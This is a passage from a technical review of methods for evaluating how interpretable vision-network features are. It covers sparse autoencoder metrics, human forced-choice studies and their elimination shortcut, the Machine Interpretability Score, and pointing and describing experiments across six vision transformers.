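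The score depends on what the captions include. In an image 224 pixels wide, each square is 56 pixels across, and a caption such as "a bird's wing with brown and white feathers" may omit the exact pattern that activates the feature. The captioning model also processes each square separately, so its caption for a patch of grass can't mention an animal elsewhere in the photograph. Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the common words in the resulting explanations were generic. A low score may therefore mean that the feature is hard to understand, that the captions omitted the relevant detail, or that the language model's reasoning was poor. The researchers suggest using models that can process the image directly, which would avoid the captioning step.

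### What a check with 16 people can establish

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with people on two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw the activations printed on the images, with no captions, and used a simpler scale of low, medium and high. For each feature, they wrote a description from five images and predicted the activations in ten more. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded five of the 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or very vague, leaving 16.

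Six of the 20 test images had no activation in any square, so a correlation can't be calculated for them. On the other 14, people and the language model tended to make more accurate predictions on the same images. The correlation between their scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

That interval runs from almost no relationship to a very strong one. It was also calculated as if the 14 images were independent, although they come from just two features, so the true uncertainty is larger. The study doesn't test the score's main use, which is to tell understandable features from confusing ones. Two features are too few to show whether the score ranks features as people would, especially when most participants could name both. If the true correlation is about 0.62, a study would need roughly 175 features to narrow the interval to between 0.52 and 0.70.

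The language model scored higher than the average participant, at 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water. Participants disagreed a good deal. For the branches feature, some wrote "tree branches", while another suggested it might relate to the bird's habitat or size. Seven of the 16 participants correctly predicted no activation in all or nearly all of the blank cases, and their descriptions were more detailed than the others'. This is only an observation from a small group, but it supports writing specific descriptions.

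### Metrics that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues also calculated the usual measures of SAE quality for 27 combinations of SAE, network and dataset. If the measures all captured interpretability, an SAE that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Only three pairs of measures had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign to the one expected. For example, sparser SAEs had feature directions that overlapped more, although according to the theory behind SAEs, sparse features should have nearly perpendicular directions.

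The AIS and the MonoSemanticity score, both meant to measure interpretability itself, also gave conflicting results. An SAE for DINOv2 had the highest AIS of all 27 combinations, at 0.43, but a MonoSemanticity score of 0.001. The highest MonoSemanticity score was 0.106, for an SAE with an AIS of 0.16.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the MonoSemanticity score is calculated. Chiaburu and colleagues give the formula in its printed form, which divides by the number of image pairs and so gives higher scores to features that fire often, whatever they depict.

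Many of the SAEs were also unusually dense. About half of the 12,288 entries were active at once in the standard SAEs and 20% in the TopK ones, whereas Colin and colleagues kept only 0.5% active. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any single score, but it may differ among well-tuned sparse dictionaries.

### Comparing features with human annotations

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) checks features against labels that people have already attached to images. It uses the CUB bird photographs, which have labels for 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. The test is whether a feature fires on the same images that carry a given label.

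Precision is the share of a feature's active images that have the attribute, and recall is the share of images with the attribute on which the feature fires. The $F_\beta$ score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, the two count equally. With β = 0.5, precision counts for more.

An SAE may split one attribute among several features, so Klotz and colleagues look for a small group of features that together match the attribute, using a method they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP). In the following example, four of six photographs show a bird with a striped breast. A 1 means that the attribute is present or the feature is active.

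| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Image 6 | $F_1$ | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped breast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Feature A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Feature C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

FBMP with β = 0.5 proceeds as follows:

1. It picks feature B, which has the highest $F_{0.5}$.
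2. It crosses out the images that B already accounts for, which leaves only image 4.
3. It scores the features again on what is left. C now matches perfectly, with a score of 1, while A scores 0.24 because it fires on four images that no longer count.
4. It adds C. The group counts as active if any member is active, so B and C together cover images 1 to 4 and $F_1$ rises from 0.86 to 1.
5. It stops, because no further feature can improve the match.

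Choosing only the feature with the highest $F_1$ would have given A and left the mistake on image 5. Combining the two features with the highest separate scores, A and B, would have kept the same mistake. Klotz and colleagues allow up to three features per attribute by default, and FBMP consistently beat single-feature matching.

The "any member" rule works when an SAE has split an attribute by type, such as striped breasts on sparrows and striped breasts on thrushes, but not when it has split the attribute into parts. Klotz and colleagues motivate the method with a "striped belly" that an SAE might split into a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies. A group that fires when either feature is active would also fire on a striped wing or a plain belly. Detecting a striped belly requires both features to be active at once, which FBMP can't express.

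The overall matching score is the average $F_1$ across attributes. Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size, because a larger dictionary has more chances to match a label by luck.

Annotations can only confirm properties that somebody labelled. A feature for "bulging eyes" looks meaningless if the eye labels cover only colour, because no label matches it. The labels can also be wrong. In one case, the features matched to a striped breast fired on birds with visible stripes, but at least one of the photographs was mislabelled.

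These SAEs use the [CLS] token, so the check also doesn't test where the property appears. The features matched to "orange upperparts" fired on birds with orange underparts. They seem to represent orange plumage in general, so an auditor who copied the label would write too narrow a description.

### Image pairs that differ in one attribute

A feature can match a label without responding to the property the label names. If the striped birds in a collection are also the only brown ones, a feature that responds to brown plumage matches "striped" perfectly. The top images for the features that Klotz and colleagues matched to "sports ball" all related to tennis, and one showed no ball.

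To separate such properties, they built two sets of image pairs with an AI image editor. In synCUB, the editor changes one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and keeps the bird, its pose and the background the same. In synCOCO, it removes one kind of object from a scene. After checks by a classifier and by people, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. People reviewed all of these scene pairs but not all of the bird pairs. A blind recheck suggested that up to about 10% of the unreviewed bird edits were faulty.

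For each pair, the researchers look at the group of features $I$ that FBMP matched to the changed attribute. With $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ equal to 1 if feature $i$ is active before and after the edit, and 0 otherwise, the response is

$$\delta = \max_{i \in I} \hat z_i - \max_{i \in I} z_i$$

This is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives $\Delta_{add}$ for the attributes the editor added and $\Delta_{rem}$ for those it removed. The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score is the difference:

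$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

Suppose the editor changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted in 100 images, giving 100 before-and-after pairs. The "spotted" group switches on in 40 pairs and off in 5, so $\Delta_{add}$ = 0.35. The "solid" group switches off in 30 and on in 10, so $\Delta_{rem}$ = −0.20. The TAPAScore is 0.55, out of a possible 2. The maximum for synCOCO is 1 because the editor only removes objects, so scores from the two sets aren't directly comparable.

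A tennis feature correctly fails this test because it stays active, and so scores 0, when the editor removes the ball but leaves the player and racket. The test can give a wrong result if the editor changes something besides the target. It also counts a feature that falls from 8 to 0.1 as unchanged, because both values are considered active.

Klotz and colleagues checked whether features for other attributes stayed the same. These features changed in about 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. The researchers consider these rates low, but 21% is high for an auditor who wants to attribute a response to a single property. Some changes may come from imperfect edits and some from features that mix several attributes.

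### Which scores can recognise an untrained SAE

An SAE with random weights has learned no concepts, so a measure of interpretability should give it a clearly lower score. Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs, an untrained one and purely random activations:

- The matching score and TAPAScore both fell clearly without training. TAPAScore dropped nearly to zero.
- The MonoSemanticity score changed little on either dataset.
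- The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which trains a predictor to link features to attributes, changed little on the bird photographs but did fall on the everyday scenes.
- CKNNA, which measures whether images that were close together in the original activation space stay close together in the SAE's features, was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones.

The CKNNA result is less surprising given that random directions can preserve the distances between vectors quite well, so similar images stay close together even when no single feature means anything. CKNNA may be useful for checking how much structure an SAE preserves, but an auditor can't use it to judge whether the features are understandable.

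Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. Even the trained SAEs matched the attributes much worse than linear classifiers trained on the original activation vectors, so the network contained information about the attributes that the matched features did not capture.

### Why moderate dictionary sizes did best

Klotz and colleagues tried dictionaries with 128 to 4,096 features. Features in larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited images. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for bird photographs, the matching score kept rising up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, both scores rose until about 512 to 1,024 features, and then TAPAScore fell for three of the four kinds of SAE.

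A plausible reason is that larger dictionaries contain narrower features. A feature for one species of woodpecker matches "striped wing" well if every member of the species has striped wings. When the editor removes the stripes, the bird is still a woodpecker, so the feature may stay active. The matching method doesn't distinguish such features from real stripe features, and a larger dictionary has more of them.

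The bird collection is also small. For two kinds of SAE, larger dictionaries reconstructed new bird images less accurately, which suggests that they had partly memorised their training images.

The best size also depends on the network and the kind of SAE. The decline was milder for DINOv2, and its Matryoshka SAEs responded best to the bird edits at the largest sizes. On CLIP's bird vectors, two kinds of SAE matched the labels best with 256 and 512 features, fewer than the vectors have dimensions. These results give no reason to prefer 512 features for an SAE trained on millions of patch tokens. A better match with labels also can't determine the best size, because on synCOCO the FBMP matching score had almost no correlation with TAPAScore.

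## Testing understanding by choosing between two images

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers usually relied on the forced-choice test to measure how well people understand features, and it let them compare whole networks. But people can sometimes pick the right image just by ruling out the wrong one, which casts doubt on some of those comparisons.

### A full trial

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the test to find out whether larger networks are easier to understand. On each trial, nine strongly activating photographs appear on the right of the screen, nine weakly activating ones on the left, and the two new photographs in the middle. The participant picks the new photograph that better matches the right-hand set and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. For a stripe neuron, the right side might show zebras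 and striped shirts, the left side plain walls, and the middle a striped awning and a lake.

In convolutional networks, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the whole image, so where the neuron fired did not affect the test.

To build the trials, the researchers ranked ImageNet's training photographs by how strongly each one activated the neuron. They used the top 180 as reference images for 20 possible trials, and the next 20 as the new images, one for each trial. They split the 180 into nine bands of 20 by rank and gave every trial one photograph from each band, so that no trial had a stronger set of references than another. They did the same with the photographs that activated the neuron least. All the strongly activating photographs in the test therefore came from the top 200 of about 1.28 million, or the top 0.02%.

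Participants began with at least five practice trials. They then completed 40 real trials, each on a different neuron, mixed with five catch trials that had obvious answers. They learned after every trial whether they had been right. The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than one catch trial, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time, among other checks. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each combination of network and reference image type. Each combination therefore had 2,520 answers, or 30 for each of 84 neurons.

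In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and 76,000 of these passed every check. The scores therefore describe people who were paying attention, which is reasonable for a test whose participants are meant to represent auditors.

### Larger networks were no easier to understand

The nine networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million learned weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some pairs differed mainly in their training. For example, one ResNet-50 was trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, and another was trained on 400 million captioned images using CLIP's method.

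With photographs as references, people chose the right image about 80% of the time for every network. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show the individual scores in a bar chart, and most of the differences between networks are not statistically significant. Colin and colleagues (2026) quote 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer that divides images into squares 32 pixels wide. People did worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to how well people understood their neurons from photographs.

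The study could have missed a small benefit from scale. The researchers designed it to detect differences of 10 percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot, individual neurons' scores had a standard deviation of 15 points. If that held in the main study, the difference between two networks' averages would have a standard error of 0.15 × √(2/84), or about 2.3 points, so a gap of three points, such as the one between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, could easily be due to chance.

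How easy neurons were to understand varied much more within a network than between networks, so a network's average score is weak evidence about any one neuron. The researchers looked for properties that would identify the understandable neurons in advance. They tested how sharply a neuron's activation map stands out from its surroundings and how rarely the neuron fires, but neither was a useful guide. Depth in the network was also a poor guide, except in the two networks trained with CLIP's method, where later layers were easier to understand.

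They also repeated the test with synthetic reference images for the seven convolutional networks. Photographs helped people more for every network, which extends what Borowski and colleagues found for one network. A ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input was among the best networks with synthetic images, but photographs still helped people far more.

### Scores fall on less extreme images

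A score of 80% means that people can usually tell the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly from those that activate it least. An auditor also needs to know how the neuron responds to ordinary photographs. To test whether people understand this, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) kept the same reference images for two networks but chose new images with less extreme activations. In the least extreme version, the strongly activating image came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations, so about 12,800 training photographs activated the neuron more strongly.

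Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy with photographs and brought accuracy with synthetic images close to chance. Moving to the 95th and 85th percentiles made the task harder still. The neurons that people found easiest in the original test did not reliably stay easy.

One objection is that the harder images may activate the neuron for a different reason than the reference images do. If a polysemantic neuron responds to both cats and cars, for example, nine reference photographs of cats would not help anyone recognise a car. The researchers checked the activations of 15 GoogLeNet neurons and found a single smooth peak in each, with no separate cluster of very high values. They take this as a sign that the harder images activate the neuron for the same reason as the reference images. This is weak evidence, because the activations for cats and cars could overlap enough to form one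 smooth peak.

### Klindt's interpretability index

The human experiment cost about $12,000. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons in the same way would cost about $25,000, so researchers looked for a computed score that could replace human participants.

Klindt and colleagues (2023) proposed an interpretability index, which is the average similarity between a feature's five top images. For top images $x_1, \dots, x_M$ with $M = 5$,

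$$II = \frac{1}{M(M-1)} \sum_{j \ne k} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

The score used here averages the similarity of every pair of a feature's top images. Suppose any two photographs of cats have a similarity of 0.8, as do any two of cars, while a cat and a car have a similarity of 0.2. A feature whose top images are five cats scores 0.8. If the top images are three cats and two cars, four of the ten pairs show the same kind of object and six show a cat and a car, so the score is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.44. The printed formula has a different divisor and also compares each image with itself, but it ranks features in the same order.

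They mainly measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in several layers of an existing network, such as AlexNet. They then gave the trials from the human study to a simulated participant, which compared each of the two new images with the nine top images and chose the new image with the closest match.

The simulated choices agreed only moderately with people's choices. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest score was 0.71, in the early layers of ResNet-50, and scores were lower in later layers. Klindt and colleagues therefore limited most of their further analysis to an early layer, where they found that some directions scored higher than neurons. The comparison with people also tests the similarity measure more than the index, because the simulated participant compares new images with top images, whereas the index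 compares top images only with one another.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) imitates the human test more closely. Its Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) estimates how likely a person is to choose correctly. The score uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look that other researchers had trained to match human judgments.

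Let $E^+$ be the nine strongly activating reference images, $E^-$ the nine weakly activating ones, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two new images. For a new image $q$, $s(q, E)$ is its average similarity to the images in set $E$. The score for one trial is

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-), \qquad p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The MIS is the average of $p$ over 20 trials. The constant α sets how confident the choices are, and the researchers chose 0.16 to match human scores on 5% of the neurons that people had tested. It has to divide the difference, because multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above 0.66, and some neurons score 0.99.

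For the stripe neuron, suppose the awning has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, so Δ = 0.3. The lake has 0.3 and 0.4, so Δ = −0.1. The two Δ values differ by 0.4, and 0.4 ÷ 0.16 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92.

The MIS tracked human answers much better than the simulated participant based on LPIPS. Across individual neurons, the MIS had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores. Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82, because each human score is based on 30 answers and is therefore noisy.

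The correlation between averages for whole networks was even higher, at 0.98, but it covers 14 conditions from only nine networks, because two appear at several levels of difficulty. Some of the agreement probably reflects differences in trial difficulty rather than differences between networks.

The researchers also used the MIS to predict how well people would do before collecting new answers. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest, then tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring neurons, worst on the low-scoring ones, and in between on neurons chosen at random. This is strong evidence that the MIS can predict which neurons people will do well or badly on in the forced-choice test.

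### What the score showed in 835 networks

Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) then computed the MIS for more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. They estimate that the same study with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

The networks' average scores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. The best neurons were about equally understandable in every network, at around 0.95, so most of the difference between networks came from their worst neurons. In the networks with the most varied scores, a separate group of neurons scored only slightly above 0.5, so their reference images hardly helped.

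Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower MIS, with a correlation of roughly −0.5. The 2023 human study had found no such relationship when it used photographs, but it compared only nine networks.

The same pattern appeared while a single ResNet-50 was training. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell over the remaining 99 passes as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

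Scores also varied between layers. They started high, dipped in the first fifth of the network, rose through most of the rest, and fell again in the last tenth. Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than layers that only rescale activations. Wider layers also scored higher, which would make sense if having more neurons reduced the need to store several features on each one. But a layer's width is often correlated with its depth, so this result doesn't show that widening a layer would make its neurons easier to understand.

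In an exploratory comparison, the MIS did not differ systematically between a layer's original neurons and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder. By contrast, Colin and colleagues found in 2024 that directions from matrix factorisation had a clear advantage in tests with people.

The ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training. Its random neurons seemed to respond largely to colour, so each neuron's top images looked alike. A neuron can therefore score well on the forced-choice test without having learned anything.

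### Choosing correctly by elimination

Participants can also use the weakly activating images to pass the test without knowing what the neuron responds to. If all nine of these images show corn and one of the new images also shows corn, the other new image must be the answer.

Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps by repeating the test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each neuron's ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. People then had almost no information about what activates the neuron, so they should have scored 50%.

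Participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%; 2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%; 1,840 trials with 46 people). Both scores are significantly above chance, and elimination helped more with ResNet-50.

Colin and colleagues conclude that each network's original score should be compared with its own baseline. When they subtract the baselines, the ranking of the two networks reverses.

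| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 83% | 80% |
| Test with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the distance from baseline to 100% | 57.5% | 56.9% |

(They give the second difference as 27 points, though their published figures make it 26.4.)

The last row shows that the reversal depends on how the correction works. Subtraction treats elimination as a fixed bonus on top of understanding. But the two can overlap, because a person who understands the feature gains nothing from also eliminating the wrong image. Suppose a person can eliminate the wrong image in a share $e$ of trials and understands the feature in a share $u$, independently, and guesses when neither applies. Their accuracy is then

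$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e)(1 - u)$$

In the control experiment $u$ is 0, so $e$ is 20% for ResNet-50 and 7.2% for ViT-B/32. With these values and the original scores, the formula gives a $u$ of 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, the same as in the last row. By this estimate, people understood the two networks about equally well.

The reversal is uncertain even after subtraction. The gap between 26.4 and 23.0 is 3.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 points if every answer is independent and each original score came from 2,520 answers. That gives a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to 7.1, and differences between neurons and between participants would probably widen it. The control experiment is convincing evidence that the test has a shortcut and that the shortcut helps more with some networks than with others, but it doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand.

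It is also debatable whether elimination should count as a shortcut, since an auditor who knows that corn never activates a neuron has learned something true about it. But this knowledge doesn't help the auditor describe what does activate the neuron, and it helps them choose in the corn example only because one of the new images happens to show corn.

### Which of the earlier conclusions survive

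Small differences between networks are the least reliable results. Elimination baselines exist for only two of the nine networks, and correcting for them removes the three-point gap between those two. The finding that the newest networks were harder to understand than GoogLeNet could also disappear after such a correction.

The finding that scale brings no large benefit is more secure. Elimination may have helped people less with a large network's neurons, which would have put that network at a disadvantage in the original test. But a baseline would not normally fall below 50%. A network with a score of 80% and a baseline of 50% would be 30 points above its baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Subtracting the baseline could therefore reveal an advantage of at most seven points, which is less than the 10 points that Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) considered important. With the other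 correction, the advantage would be only 2.5 points (60% against 57.5%).

The finding that accuracy drops on less extreme images also still holds, but the drop has an additional explanation. The weakly activating new image became less extreme too, so it probably resembled the weak references less and was harder to eliminate. Either way, people who scored around 80% on extreme images were much less accurate at predicting the neuron's response to more ordinary ones.

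Elimination may also explain part of the advantage of photographs over synthetic images, since a set of weakly activating synthetic images may be harder to recognise as "corn". Even so, synthetic images were no more helpful than photographs in the 2021 test with partly covered photographs, which prevents this kind of elimination.

The shortcut is built into the MIS formula, which raises the score when the wrong image resembles the weak references. In the stripe example, suppose uninformative images replace the strong references, and the awning and the lake each have a similarity of 0.3 to them. The awning's Δ is then 0 and the lake's is still −0.1. The difference of 0.1 gives a probability of 0.65, although nothing in the references indicates stripes. High agreement with human scores doesn't solve this problem, since the human scores contain the same shortcut.

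The 835 networks' scores could therefore differ partly because some networks' weakly activating images are easier to rule out than others'. This could also help explain why more accurate networks score lower. Researchers could check this without recruiting participants by recomputing the MIS with middle-ranked photographs as the strong references. Klindt's index avoids the problem because it uses only top images, but it matches human results less closely.

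### What has replaced the test

Results from before 2025 are now mainly a historical baseline, because they concern single neurons, whereas most newer studies inspect dictionary features. They also predate DINOv3, a general-purpose network that auditors now encounter.

Newer automated measures also separate problems that a single forced-choice score combines. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) turns a feature's example images into vectors that represent their meaning and computes four measures from them. Clarity is how easy it is to see a common theme in the examples, and polysemanticity is whether they have several distinct meanings. Similarity compares one feature with another, and redundancy is how much the features in a set duplicate each other. User studies compared the first three measures with human judgments.

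Colin and colleagues (2026) replaced the choice between two images with human tests of localizability and semanticity. They also found no link between how well a network performs and how well people understand its features, which supports the earlier finding that better networks are not automatically easier to understand.

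## Testing understanding by pointing and describing

When people point to or describe a feature, they have no wrong image to rule out, so they can't use the shortcut that inflated forced-choice scores. Colin and colleagues (2026) used both tasks to compare six vision transformers, and their study is the main human evidence on the networks that auditors now work with. Two of the six, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned from labelled images and serve as the baseline. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers train once on a very large collection of images and then reuse for many purposes. People found the features of all four harder to understand than those of ViT-B.

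### What the participants did

The researchers recruited about 440 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They kept the answers of people who passed at least four of six practice trials, got all four attention checks right and finished within three standard deviations of the average time. That left 377 people and about 13,400 of the more than 15,000 answers.

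In both tasks, people first saw a MACO synthetic image of a feature and nine top images, each with a RISE heatmap. In the pointing task, 228 people then saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be strongest. The instructions warned them that this might not be on the main object. In the describing task, the other 149 people wrote one sentence about what the feature represents and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

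Each network had 1,677 pointing trials, with an average of slightly less than one usable click per trial. This is enough data to compare networks but gives almost no information about any single feature. The describing task used about 300 features per network, spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest to locate, and collected about 2.5 usable descriptions per feature.

### Scoring a click

To score a click, the researchers make a RISE heatmap of the new photograph, smooth it, and look up the value $v$ at the clicked point. They convert this value to a percentile $p$, the share of pixels whose value is no higher. They do the same for the heatmap's mean value, which gives $p_\mu$. The score is

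$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\,\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean lies at the 70th percentile. A click at the 94th percentile is 24 points above the mean, out of a possible 30, so it scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.90. A click at the 35th percentile is halfway between the mean and the bottom, so it scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

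The formula uses the mean because the same percentile means different things on different heatmaps. If a feature responds to one small spot, a few very high values might pull the mean up to the 90th percentile. A click at the 80th percentile then misses the spot and scores 0.44. On an evenly graded heatmap with its mean at the 50th percentile, a click at the same percentile scores 0.80.

Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but random clicks would not usually average 0.5. They wrote that random clicks would average 0.5 in the first version of the paper, from May 2026, but removed the sentence from the current version. A random click is equally likely to land at any percentile. Clicks below the mean average 0.25 and clicks above it average 0.75, so the overall average is $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, which is 0.40 in the first example and 0.30 for the small spot. Networks whose features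 respond to small areas are therefore at a slight disadvantage.

A bigger worry is that people could do well by clicking on the main object. Every feature in the test matters to the network's label for the photograph, so many of the features probably lie on the object that the label names. Someone who ignored the examples and always clicked on the turtle in a turtle photograph might score well above 0.5. Colin and colleagues measured a baseline for the forced-choice test but report none for pointing. If one network's features lie on the main object more often than another's, clicking on that object would raise the first network's score more.

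### Scoring a description

The researchers score descriptions in two ways. Plausibility measures whether a description fits the images. The researchers cut a 96 by 96 pixel crop around the brightest point of each top image's heatmap and compare CLIP's vectors for the crops with its vector for the description. With $t$ for the description's vector and $c_1, \dots, c_9$ for those of the crops,

$$P = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \cos(t, c_i)$$

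The scores range only from 0.13 to 0.35 because CLIP's vectors for text and images are never very close. The chance level is 0.19, the average similarity between descriptions and images from different features.

When descriptions are scored against crops, one that names the right part of an object scores higher than one that names only the object. For the feature that seems to respond to a stingray's eyes, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against whole images. Against crops, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 and "stingray" scored 0.261.

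Agreement measures how similarly different people describe a feature. A language model called MPNet turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of descriptions. If three descriptions have pairwise similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, the agreement is 0.5. People can agree and still be wrong, for example if all three write "stingray" for a feature that responds to any bulging eyes.

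The confidence ratings help explain a poor score. Low confidence and low agreement suggest that the feature is ambiguous, but if people are confident and plausibility is low, they may have misread it.

### Foundation models scored below ViT-B

The table shows the median localizability, plausibility and agreement for each network. Localizability is a percentage, with a nominal chance level of 50.

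| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B on localizability, plausibility and agreement, and Colin and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant. ViT-S also scored higher than the foundation models on plausibility and agreement, but its localizability score was less than one point above those of CLIP and DINOv3. In the current version of the paper, Colin and colleagues therefore claim only that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised network of the same size. In the first version, they claimed that foundation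 models were less interpretable than both supervised networks.

People could usually locate features even in the lowest-scoring network. If the mean of every heatmap lay at the 70th percentile, a score of 86 would put the click at about the 92nd percentile and a score of 71 at about the 83rd. The differences in plausibility are harder to interpret, because the best and worst networks are 0.021 apart, less than the gap between the scores for "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" on a single feature.

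The three measures ranked the networks similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84. Colin and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures reflect a stable property of the networks, and suggest that one task may be enough in future. However, the two tasks used the same kinds of example images and heatmaps, and the describing task took its features from the pointing task, so similar results from separately designed studies would be more convincing.

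### Confidence did not always match accuracy

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Colin and colleagues warn that a network can feel more interpretable than it is, and they note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

This warning rests largely on DINOv2. The other five networks rank almost the same by confidence as by localizability, with only ViT-S and CLIP swapping places. The averages also span only 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

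Mistakes about individual features matter more to an auditor than a network's average. Colin and colleagues show examples of features that people named confidently but inaccurately, and others that they named well despite low confidence. Feeling certain about a description is therefore a poor reason for an auditor to skip testing it on new images.

### What went with higher scores

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the networks that could explain the scores. They tested the networks on three tasks: naming the object in ImageNet photographs, labelling every part of a scene in the ADE20K dataset, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. They also measured locality, which is how much a feature's activation is concentrated in a small part of the image.

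Locality uses the Hoyer index, which is higher when a heatmap's values are concentrated in fewer pixels. The same group had earlier used the index to measure how widely a direction spreads over neurons. In a heatmap of 100 pixels with 4 pixels at 1 and the rest at 0, the index is (10 − 4/2)/(10 − 1) = 0.89. With 64 pixels at 1, it is (10 − 64/8)/(10 − 1) = 0.22. The researchers average the index over each feature's top nine images and then over all the features in the network.

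Other measures compare the network with people. Some use an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. A coarse version might show a buffalo, a spider and some grass, while a fine version might show butterflies of similar species. A network is aligned with people if its vectors lead to the same choices. THINGS, NIGHTS and Levels are collections of such human judgments.

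The table gives the correlation between each property and each measure of understanding across the six networks. An asterisk marks a result significant at the 5% level.

| Property of the network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Scene labelling | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches into objects | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
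| Use of the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Fine similarity (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Fine similarity (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Coarse similarity (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coarse similarity (THINGS) | 0.84* | 0.85* | 0.85* |
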